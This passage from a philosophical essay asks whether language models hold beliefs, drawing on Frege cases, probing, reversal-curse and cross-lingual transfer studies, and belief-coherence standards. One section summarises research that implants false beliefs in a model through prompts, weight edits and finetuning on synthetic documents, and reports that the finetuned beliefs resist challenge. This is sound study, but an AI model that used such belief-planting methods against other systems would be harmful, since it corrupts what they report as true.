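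A simple probe identified who had done what almost perfectly from the full activations. It did worse from the workspace alone than from a random portion of the activations of the same size. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with a role changed whom two of the models named as the doer, but affected the binding no more than control pushes did. Removing the ten most active workspace directions damaged binding in only one of the three models.

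So a model can represent who did what in a place researchers would miss if they used only the most convenient tool. The experiment also bears on sentences that differ in wording but have the same content, such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse was treated by the doctor." If one probe reads the roles correctly from both, the model's vectors for them presumably have something in common. The vectors still differ in other respects, and it isn't obvious which of those differences should count as differences of vehicle.

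### Does the model contain the proposition or does the probe assemble it?

When a probe outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy), its designers have chosen the relation *lives in* and the probe has combined the pieces, so the output does not show that the model has an inner sentence to that effect. Similarly, a detective can infer from a coat in the hall and a train ticket in its pocket that a guest came from Leeds, even though nothing in the house contains that statement.

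In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave models stories about beakers of coloured liquid and tried to read the contents of each beaker from the activations. They wrote a candidate proposition in English, in the form "the second beaker has" followed by an amount and a colour, and ran this sentence through a language model to get a vector. They then averaged the eight vectors for the words that had introduced that beaker in the story, and used a trained classifier to compare the two results. Success means that the activations carry information about the beaker, but the probe supplied the full proposition in a form we could recognise.

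Larger models don't necessarily gather such information in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes tests with seven boxes that hold up to three objects each, whose contents change during the text. Using yes-or-no probes for 100 possible objects, the researchers found that Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the last token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. If such a model can still correctly output a given box's contents, it may be combining information from several places when it is asked.

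Decoding information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on written records of the board game Othello and found that probes could decode the state of the board. When they altered the activations for one square, the model's next moves became legal for the altered board, which shows that the model was using the information. But Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that the model had learned a large collection of separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Each rule may contribute to a good move without any single item in the model meaning "there is a black disc on e4".

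The edited belief about the Eiffel Tower has a similar weakness. After the edit, the model's advice to people who want to see the tower is to fly to Rome, so the change spreads to related answers. But when the prompt is "Rome has a tower called", the model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edit had replaced one inner sentence with another, and the model could use that sentence to complete prompts that start from either the tower or Rome, it should have completed this one too.

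None of this shows that models lack beliefs. Chalmers points out that a system can have attitudes to propositions without a language of thought, and Stalnaker's Angus, with his mental map, was an example. But Fodor's more specific kind of belief report also attributes a particular vehicle to the believer. If the information that Greg lives in Italy is spread over many components, and different questions draw on different ones, there may be no single vehicle to attribute.

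### Agents that write down what they believe

For some AI systems, we can read the vehicles in a file. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a written memory. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent records its observations as English sentences. The language model, GPT-3.5, scores these memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which is also stored in the file. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and added their suggestions to its plan.

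Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes P when its memory contains a declarative sentence "with P as its content". The sentences can be true or false and they affect what the agent does, so the agent appears to satisfy Fodor's theory quite literally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of such agents, "Their language of thought is English!" Whether the sentences really have content depends on the debate about reference. Sentences that a person put into the memory file at the start have a human author, but the claim that the agent's own notes have content needs one of the defences already discussed.

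Suppose an agent's file contains "Tully was an orator" but doesn't mention Cicero. A visitor asks whether Cicero was an orator. The program first has the language model look for relevant memories, and the model may miss the line about Tully. If it finds the line, it still needs the information that Tully is Cicero, which can only come from its weights. Most large models were trained on many texts about Cicero and could answer without the file, so invented names would work better in an experiment. But suppose this model's weights contain no information about him, and the agent answers that it doesn't know.

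Whether the agent believes that Cicero was an orator depends on what names contribute to content. If a name contributes only the person it stands for, then "Tully was an orator" and "Cicero was an orator" have the same content, and on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal the agent believes that Cicero was an orator despite its answer. If names contribute something finer, the agent has no such belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't specify how finely to divide content, so their proposal leaves the question open.

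Fodor's account handles the case well. The agent has a belief with the right content, and its vehicle is the sentence "Tully was an orator". The report that the agent believes Cicero was an orator is therefore true on the less specific reading but false on the more specific one, which requires a vehicle corresponding to the words "Cicero was an orator". Anyone can check this by searching the file, whereas we have to guess at François's mental names for Romain Gary.

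If the file also includes the line "Tully is Cicero", the agent can combine the two sentences and answer yes, and it may go on to plan a visit to hear Cicero speak. The agent now behaves like someone who believes that Cicero was an orator, but a search of the file for "Cicero was an orator" still finds nothing. Conversely, a sentence may stay in the file for months and have no effect on what the agent does, because the program never retrieves it. The functional role that Fodor included in his account of belief therefore matters a lot here, and nobody can determine it from the file's text alone.

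Kripke's Paderewski case makes the problem harder. Suppose that the file contains "Paderewski played the piano beautifully" and, many lines later, "Paderewski spoke for the government", and that the agent treats these as notes about two men. Fodor would say that the agent has two inner names that differ in form. But the name is written the same way in both notes. If there are two inner names, the difference between them must lie in the surrounding notes or in the vectors that the language model computes when it reads each line. To find the difference in the vectors, we would again need a way to tell when two vectors are the same vehicle.

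## Do models treat differently worded sentences with the same content alike?

Capable models usually do equally well on paraphrases of a question in one language. They do worse when a question reverses the order of the sentence they learned the fact from, or when it uses a different script. There is less evidence about sentences that differ only in which name they use for something, the case philosophers have discussed most.

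A chatbot picks each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the very same question. If it answers two sentences with the same content differently, there are at least three possible causes:

- The model lacks the information that the two sentences agree. It has learned about Cicero, say, and nothing in it connects him with Tully. This is a true Frege case.
- The model has that information and fails to use it when it answers.
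- The model's answers vary just as much when someone repeats the same sentence. If it says yes to "Was Cicero an orator?" only six times out of ten, one yes about Cicero and one no about Tully tell us nothing about the names.

Only the first cause puts a model in Lois Lane's position. An experimenter can ask each question many times to see whether the third cause is enough to explain a difference. The first two can be separated by letting the model reason before it answers, or by giving it a list of answers to choose from. A model that has the information may then answer correctly, while one that lacks it should do no better than guessing.

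### Reversed statements

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time". A model that had learned a sentence of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer a question that started from B, such as who directed "A Journey through Time".

In this example the content is the same, because if Barrington is the director, then the director is Barrington. But "dogs are animals" doesn't imply "animals are dogs", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B doesn't always give a fair test. Whether other pairs have the same content depends on how finely we divide content. "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" are true in the same situations, at least if we hold the marriage rules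 fixed, but someone who thinks propositions have structure could say the two contain different relations.

The reversal curse mainly affects facts that a model learned in training and stores in its weights. Models are much more flexible with facts in the prompt, as Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) note in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. In one experiment, they trained a small network from scratch on 1,000 made-up entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training data contained both directions of nearly every fact, but only one direction of 200 test facts. After ordinary training to predict the next token, the network scored close to 0% on the missing directions. It had seen thousands of examples of how the relations reverse, so it didn't lack evidence for the general rule. Random variation between answers can't explain such a low score either.

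Accuracy improved when the experimenters hid parts of a sentence and trained networks to fill them in, so that a network sometimes had to supply A when given B. It rose to about 100% on the made-up relations. On facts about fictional celebrities, one model reached 86.4% and another 45.0%. When the experimenters never hid A, accuracy fell to 0% again.

Even the improved networks apparently didn't store each fact in a form that works in both directions. Their activations for a fact were far from their activations for its reverse. A simple probe could hardly distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and some other fact. For one training method, this was true even when the other fact was entirely unrelated. We would expect roughly this if the networks had two vehicles for one content, though the probe could have missed a more complicated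 link between the two.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the reversal curse to the order of the training text rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations. In its controlled experiments, training on both orders largely removed the problem.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a stranger remedy in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A model with a billion weights then answered about 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. Frege thought sentences like "Cicero is Cicero" were trivial, and the added sentences seem to contain no information about who is married to whom.

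Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified one-layer network. We can picture its weights as a table that records how strongly each name raises the score of each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills in the part of the table that leads from the As to the Bs. A reversed question needs the part that leads from the Bs to the As. Let the margin be the score of the right A minus the score of a wrong one:

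- After training on the forward facts alone, margin = 0, so the network can't choose between the As.
- After training on the forward facts and the identity statements, margin > 0.

The identity statements fill in the links from each name to itself. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits all the data (in a precise mathematical sense of "simplest"), and the simplest table with those links also has the reverse ones. The proof assumes that the network represents a relation and its inverse by exactly opposite vectors, which is an idealization. The experiment with the larger model doesn't depend on this assumption, and its result is evidence against the first cause. The added sentences didn't supply the missing facts, so the forward sentences must already have contained the information the model needed.

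The best evidence for large commercial models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to each question about them from 13 models. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is where Oasis first played, and the reverse question is which band first played at the Boardwalk.

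Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the crucial words and seeing whether it could supply them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the direct questions about facts it had stored and 74% of the reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

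This gap is much smaller than in the experiments with invented facts, presumably because Wikipedia facts also appear elsewhere, in both orders. It also seems to come mostly from the second cause. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Random variation alone doesn't explain the gap, because it would affect both directions. Part of the gap may arise because some reverse questions are harder, since a model has to search through more bands than clubs, but that is still a difficulty in finding the answer and not a sign that the answer is missing.

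### Two names for one thing

Small changes in a name don't seem to matter much. Russian entries in the database Wikidata list people with the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", which sounds bureaucratic in a sentence. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) found no consistent effect of such variations on how well models retrieve facts. But the two forms of Tolstoy's name contain the same words, so they differ much less than "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for the same man. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks how training texts refer to people, suggests that using "Donald Trump" or a substitute like "the 47th president" in a text may affect learning.

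Researchers who edit the facts in a model have turned Frege's puzzle into a routine test. For example, *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) changes whom the model names as the sibling of the singer Prince, then asks the same question using his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson. *UniEdit* (2025) includes similar questions, and also one on whether two descriptions pick out the same thing. This last question helps to explain why a model gives the edited answer under only one of two names. If the model recognises that both names belong to one person, it isn't in a Frege case.

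The editing method that Chalmers describes changed the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome only when the question was asked in one direction, and it handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. A model that can translate between English and French has the information that these two words mean the same, so the first cause is unlikely. But the editing method itself may be at fault. The third cause also remains possible unless someone repeats each prompt and counts the answers.

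Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared edits of this kind with other ways of giving a model a false belief. They used 24 false claims, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F and not at 350°F, and they tried three methods on the model Llama 3.3 70B:

- They put the claim in the instructions that the model receives before a conversation.
- They edited particular weights, one short sentence at a time.
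- They trained the model on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written by another model as if the claim were true.

They then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. The model mostly used the false temperature after reading it in its instructions or training on the documents, but rarely did so after edits to its weights. Since training on documents worked for the same model, it evidently had the information that connects cake recipes with oven code, so the first cause doesn't explain why the edits failed to spread. The difference was also too large to be random variation.

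Only the beliefs instilled by training on documents held up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns. The document-trained model usually stood by its claim, except when the claim was obviously false. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet called that law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Both tasks involved the same claim and no second name for anything, so the inconsistency can't be explained by a failure to connect two names for the same thing.

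In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) added identity statements to the training data of a model with 2.8 billion weights and looked for their effects, which none of the experiments above does. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced many of their names with random strings. The model might then train on the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". For some people, the training data also contained an identity statement, roughly "Define xyz Cleopatra". After training, they asked the model new questions about xyz.

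The model answered more of the new questions correctly for strings with a true identity statement than for strings without one. The experimenters repeated the whole procedure 20 times with different strings, so an accident of one training run can't explain the improvement. The natural explanation is that the model used an identity it had met in one text to answer a question in another, since the second group of strings lacked that identity. But even without an identity statement, the model did nearly as well as it did for people who kept their own names. Knowing several facts about xyz was often enough for it to work out others.

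The order of the identity statement also mattered. When the real name came before the random string, the model could almost never identify xyz. Yet "Cleopatra is xyz" and "xyz is Cleopatra" contain the same information, because identity is symmetric. A model that learns the identity in the first order seems to be in a Frege case, even though its training data contained the missing premise.

To answer a question about Tully from a fact about Cicero, a model has to combine the facts that Tully is Cicero and that Cicero denounced Catiline. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied inferences of the same form. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with the two facts always in separate documents. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

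The models recalled each fact almost perfectly. They usually combined the two facts when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. This is a clear example of the second cause, because the near-perfect recall rules out the first cause and shows that the models weren't just giving variable answers.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the facts were stored in the wrong layers. A network works through its layers in order, so it has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. They trained the first fact into the early layers and the second into later ones, but this didn't help. The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same document or the same prompt. They also often succeeded when only one fact was invented. For example, a model that learned that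 Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

A model may do better with real names than these experiments suggest, because many texts mention that Cicero and Tully are the same man, often alongside facts about him. Many current models also reason before they answer, and even the 2024 models could connect two separate facts when they did so.

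### The same fact in different languages

Suppose a model learns a fact from Arabic text and someone asks about it in English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much the Arabic text helps. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that Cultramive is a company selling silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each into a new model's training data between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. Then they fitted this equation to the model's scores on multiple-choice questions in language A:

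accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The ratio 100 × β_B / β_A is the value of one exposure in the other language as a percentage of the value of one in the language of the question. If language made no difference, the ratio would be 100%. It was 0.9% for English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, and 1.9% for English and Russian. A larger model with 7 billion weights reached only 5.9%.

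English and Arabic differ in many ways, so Gaber and colleagues also made a second copy of English. It had the same words, grammar and spelling, but every word had a separate token, so the two copies had no tokens in common. Transfer between them was about zero, even when the training texts were otherwise identical.

This is close to a pure Frege case. Nothing in the training data indicates that a token in one copy means the same as its counterpart in the other. The models did learn facts within each copy, so variation in their answers can't explain why almost nothing carried over between them. The two copies have exactly the same patterns, so a capable enough learner could in principle match them, but the models didn't. Their vectors for the two copies had similar arrangements, and a mathematical transformation could largely align them, but each token's vector wasn't near its counterpart's.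 So the similar arrangements that Søgaard found across languages don't prove that a model has linked the languages.

When the experimenters forced matching words to share 20% of their vectors, transfer rose to 8.6%, and at 50% it rose to 82.7%. They also replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart from a dictionary before training, and transfer from natural text rose from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%. In both cases, they supplied links between words that training had not linked.

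A second experiment gives a less extreme result. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers trained a model further on Persian text after removing mentions of the people and things they would later ask about. The model then correctly answered 39.9% of Persian questions about facts it could have learned only in English, compared with 26.0% for a baseline without transfer. Some facts therefore transferred, but most did not. Removing the names shows that the Persian answers came from English, but it doesn't show which of the three causes explains the failures.

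Large models are trained on far more text, including translations and names that look alike in several languages. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested five of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. Many of their questions came from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could correctly give 1992 as the year the sports organisation Kreeda Bharti was established when asked in Hindi, but it often got the year wrong in Hebrew.

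If the model had no link between the Hebrew name and what it had learned in Hindi, its Hebrew answers should be guesses from almost any period. Instead they scattered around the right year. Piratla and colleagues describe the two possibilities with a list of scores z, one for each possible answer. If the model has the link, the probabilities in both languages come from the same scores:

P(answer in the source language) ∝ exp(α_s z)
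P(answer in the other language) ∝ exp(α_t z), with α_t smaller than α_s

The smaller number flattens the probabilities, so the model is less certain, but the best answer stays the same. If the link is missing, the scores themselves differ, and so does the best answer. Averaging many answers can test which case holds, because it should make the results in different languages match in the first case but not in the second.

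Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to every question in every language. As they combined more of these answers, the results became more similar across languages. They estimate that the first pattern fits about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and about 95% of the questions in another test that mixed languages within one question.

This is the best evidence for the third cause, but the Hebrew answers vary when someone repeats the Hebrew question, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Yet the Hindi answers vary less, so the language still affects how confident the model is, though not which answer it gives most often. Williamson's example of people who are more confident about George Orwell than about Eric Blair is similar, although there the difference in confidence is large enough to change which answer they favour.

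These models still lose a lot in practice. GPT-5 answered correctly in both the original language and another language in 50.9% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 51.3%. When the experimenters added five translations of the question to the prompt, the figures rose to 54.8% and 55.6%. (Some of the remaining failures are questions that the models couldn't answer in any language.)

Much of the difficulty comes from names. In Gemini 2.0 models, putting the original names into a translated question closed 60 to 70% of the gap between languages. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found that script is the main factor. They tested five models that reason before answering and adjusted for how well each model reads each language. Models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the language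 of the question shared a script with the language of the source. Once they accounted for script, whether the two languages were related, or even the same, made no significant difference.

They then started the models' reasoning with the key name in its original language. Accuracy on questions that crossed scripts rose by 2.1 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for other questions. A control with the same opening words but no name showed that the opening alone wasn't responsible. On the questions that improved, the models had the fact but needed help connecting it with the name in the question. It isn't clear whether the models lacked that connection or failed to use it.

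To find out, Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. Both improved slightly, one from 18.1% to 18.9% on the Wikipedia questions. The training was meant to teach a way of reasoning, not the missing answers, so these gains point to the second cause. But they are so small that the first could still explain most of the remaining gap between scripts.

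### Paraphrases within one language

Ordinary paraphrase causes the least trouble of the four kinds of rewording. Calderon and colleagues wrote each question in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one more natural. They ran 104 statistical tests on 13 models, with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference between the two wordings.

This result is limited because the tests compared only a model's overall scores across the whole set of facts. If a model knew half of the facts only in the first wording and the other half only in the second, its two scores would be the same. That is very unlikely, but a smaller effect of this kind could go unnoticed. One could look for it by comparing, for each fact, the eight answers to one wording of the question with the eight answers to the other.

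In Gaber's experiment with invented facts, the models were trained on many differently worded documents about each fact, and the test questions never appeared in training. Repeated exposure to a fact in one language still improved the answers in that language. So models can easily transfer a fact between wordings within English, while transferring hardly any of it from one copy of English to the other. The obvious difference is that two paraphrases share most of their tokens, including the name.

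Changing the task as well as the wording is a harder test, and Smolin and Wilder report that the most capable models are also much less sensitive to these changes.

### An experiment that would isolate a Frege case

To find out whether a model's answers differ because it lacks an identity, an experimenter would have to control which identities it has learned. The experiment could go like this:

1. Invent 400 people and give each of them two unrelated names, such as Ostrel Vane and Mabrin Toke.
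2. Train a model on documents that state a fact under the first name, for instance that Ostrel Vane repairs church organs. Use the second name in other documents with unrelated facts, so that the model has met both names.
3. Choose half of the pairs at random and add identity statements in several wordings and both orders. For the other half, add sentences that contain both names without saying whether they belong to one person, such as "The index lists the names Ostrel Vane and Mabrin Toke."
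4. Ask about each fact 20 times under each name, with and without time to reason. Ask separately who Mabrin Toke is.

The neutral sentences in step 3 are necessary because a model might associate two names just from seeing them together. Both orders are necessary because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that an identity statement in the wrong order can be almost useless.

Let p₁ be the share of correct answers under the first name, p₂ the share under the second, and g the share the model would get by guessing. Then

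transfer = (p₂ − g) / (p₁ − g)

which is 1 if the second name works as well as the first, and 0 if it is no better than guessing. The table gives invented numbers for three possible results, with g at 10%.

| Invented result | First name | Second name, immediate answer | Second name, after reasoning | Transfer for immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity statement | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
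| Identity statement, and the model uses it | 90% | 86% | 90% | 0.95 |
| Identity statement, and the model fails to use it | 90% | 12% | 84% | 0.03 |

If the first two rows turned out to be right, the model would be in a Frege case only when it was not given the identity statement. The third row would be an example of the second cause, since the model can use the identity when it has time to reason.

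To check for the third cause, the experimenter splits the 20 answers under each name into two batches of ten. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the model is right half the time under either name, and two batches under the same name differ in accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. If batches under different names also differ by about 18 points, the choice of name makes no detectable difference.

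The people in the experiment are invented, so in the half without identity statements it is hard to see what makes "Ostrel Vane" and "Mabrin Toke" two names for one person, apart from the experimenter's intention. Real things that are new to the model would be better. The experimenter could give two names to each of 400 trees in a park and train the model on each tree's species and age. On Kripke's view, the two names would refer to the same tree because of how the experimenter introduced them, even if the model had no information connecting them.

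Four published studies come close to parts of this experiment, but none combines all the comparisons for two names of one thing in a single language. Krasheninnikov and colleagues added identity statements for some names and not for others, but they used a small, older model and facts about famous people, and they repeated the training 20 times rather than repeating single questions. Balesni and colleagues compared immediate answers with answers after reasoning, but their linking fact was a marriage, not an identity. Gaber and colleagues studied something very like the half of the experiment without identity statements. Piratla and colleagues measured how much answers vary when a question is repeated, but only for questions in different languages.

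## When a model's answers change with the wording, does it have fine-grained beliefs or none?

Suppose a model is given a description of a room. It answers yes when asked whether the cup is to the right of the dog, but no when asked whether the dog is to the left of the cup. It may have two beliefs, as Lois has one about Superman and another about Clark Kent. It may have no belief about where the cup is and only respond to the wording. Or it may have a single belief that one of the questions failed to elicit.

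### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the cup and dog examples in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for beliefs inside the model because they think its behaviour provides too little evidence. To learn which of two events a person thinks is likelier, we can offer a dollar if the event they pick happens, and see which they pick. A model's pick may not show what it believes, because the model can't collect the dollar and may not want it.

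They propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy: what we read from the representation is mostly true, on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the beliefs we read are roughly consistent, obey the laws of probability, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
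- Uniformity: the same method of reading works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

All four criteria come in degrees. We judge accuracy as we would when interpreting a stranger's language, starting with simple matters such as whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. An experimenter then shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

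Coherence includes a condition called semantic coherence, which requires the measured belief to stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning. We must therefore measure the same belief for the two sentences about the cup and the dog. If we don't, our method is tracking the wording rather than how the model takes the world to be.

The standard leaves open how finely to divide meanings, though. Herrmann and Levinstein also say they wouldn't know what to make of a model with very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". These sentences differ slightly in meaning, since the second allows the two numbers to be equal. They have the same intension, but so do all mathematical truths, and we can't require a model to be equally sure of all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein say the two sentences in the cup case express the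 same state of affairs, but "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" arguably do too.

### Probes that fail on negated sentences

Early probes fell far short of semantic coherence, though it may look easy to satisfy. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to roughly chance, between 40 and 60% depending on the layer and the training method. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

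Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that finds beliefs using coherence instead of accuracy, which means we can test for them without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer should be sure that the number is either even or odd. This method also turned out to be fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties besides belief, such as being believed by most Westerners, are coherent in this way.

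The probes failed in these cases, but the model may still have had a belief that they missed. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues, who concluded that models track truth along two directions in their activations, a general truth direction and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The table shows a simplified version, with 1 and −1 for the two ends of each direction.

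| Sentence | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't distinguish the two directions, because they always agree on those sentences. If the probe learns to use their sum, it separates true from false affirmative sentences perfectly but does no better than chance on negated ones. A probe that used only the general direction would classify all four sentences correctly. So what we read from a model can be incoherent even if the model represents the facts consistently. This doesn't establish that models have beliefs, and Friedman and Duede report that there is still no consensus on whether they do.

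### Lois would fail the test

Even a perfect measurement would show that Lois has very different degrees of belief in "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly". If these sentences express one state of affairs, she violates semantic coherence. A strict version of the standard would then deny that she has any belief on the matter. We could no longer explain why she is calm when Superman steps off a roof but would be terrified if Clark did.

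Herrmann and Levinstein require only that a believer be coherent enough, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. Lois meets this standard easily because she is consistent about most things. But if we score her overall coherence, her answers about Clark count as a small defect, like a slip in arithmetic, even though she has reasoned well from what she knows. The score also doesn't settle what to say about the one topic on which she fails.

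The way Lois's answers vary is a more useful guide. As long as we call him Clark, she denies that he can fly, however we phrase the question. She would bet against it and pull him back from a window ledge. Her answers change when we change the name, and rarely otherwise. If a model's answers about the cup also changed when someone added a comma or said "please", there would be no such pattern, and it would be hard to say what its separate beliefs were.

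### Only where the model accepts that the sentences agree

We could weaken the standard so that it allows for Lois. Let b(S) be the measured degree of belief in a sentence S, between 0 and 1.

- Strict demand: if S and S\* have the same content, then b(S) = b(S\*).
- Weaker demand: if the model accepts that S is true if and only if S\* is true, then b(S) = b(S\*).

Lois doesn't accept that Superman can fly if and only if Clark can, so the weaker demand permits her answers. Acceptance also comes in degrees, and probability theory gives a version for that:

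|b(S) − b(S\*)| ≤ 1 − b(S if and only if S\*)

This holds because S and S\* can differ in probability only through possibilities in which one is true and the other false. The total probability of those possibilities is the right-hand side. The weaker demand therefore follows from the requirement that beliefs obey the laws of probability, provided that the probabilities attach to sentences or to something equally fine-grained.

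Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sentence about the cup, 0.4 to the one about the dog, and 0.97 to the claim that they agree. The gap between the first two is 0.5, but the formula allows only 0.03, so the three probabilities are incoherent. Now suppose it assigns 0.9 to "George Orwell wrote *1984*", 0.1 to "Eric Blair wrote *1984*", and 0.15 to the claim that these agree. The gap is 0.8, which is within the permitted 0.85. In this second case, the model seems to have two beliefs and to lack the information that Orwell was Blair.

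The weaker demand requires us to know what the model accepts before we can test what it believes, and the model might accept "S if and only if S\*" in one wording and reject it in another. This apparent circularity would be a real problem only if we used the demand to define belief. Otherwise, we can measure everything first and then check whether the results are consistent. The laws of probability also relate beliefs only to other beliefs, and they are still a useful test.

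A more serious worry is that the demand is too easy to meet. A program could store a separate number for every sentence and deny that any two sentences agree in truth value. This program would violate the laws of probability, because at least two of any three sentences must have the same truth value. But if the program instead gives 0.5 to every claim of agreement, those laws allow its numbers for any two sentences to differ by up to 0.5, including the sentences about the cup and the dog.

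We could exclude such a program by requiring a believer to accept certain inferences. A model that doesn't see the connection between "left" and "right" hardly understands the words. However, this brings back the problem of finding inferences that anyone who understands a word must accept, and Williamson's Penny seems to understand "furze" and "gorse" without accepting that they are the same plant. The best version of the requirement is probably that a model must accept most of the inferences that competent speakers accept, without requiring any particular one.

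### From the next token to a proposition

All these tests assume that we can find b(S) in the first place. A language model computes probabilities for tokens, and the probability that a word comes next in a text is not a degree of belief in a proposition. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to get from one to the other. They give the model the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Call this sum as(p), and let ds(p) be the sum for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in p is then

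cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model assents with probability 0.72, dissents with probability 0.18, and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.90, the total probability of assent or dissent, keeps evasive answers from lowering the credence. The method won't work for a model that lies.

To use the formula, we have to replace p with a sentence. The formula allows the sentence about the cup and the sentence about the dog to give different numbers. Averaging over several wordings would help, but we would first have to decide which wordings express the same proposition.

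Hofweber and colleagues also give a reason to deny that some models have beliefs, however consistent their answers are. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a state in a model trained only to predict text is defective only if it leads to bad predictions. They argue that later training that rewards truthful answers can change this, so a finished chatbot may have beliefs even if the text-predictor it came from had none.

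*Position: Express Your Doubts* argues that token probabilities should not be read as probabilities about the world, because different uses of a model call for different probabilities. For example, a model that imitates what people write should give "Sydney" substantial probability after "The capital of Australia is", since many people make that mistake, while a model that answers questions should give it almost none.

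*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* provides some evidence on the other side. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues sampled answers from models that had only learned to predict the next token. The models were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, which roughly means that when they were 70% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. So training on tokens can produce something like confidence in what an answer says. But any such measure has to treat some differently worded answers as the same, and the experimenter decides which.

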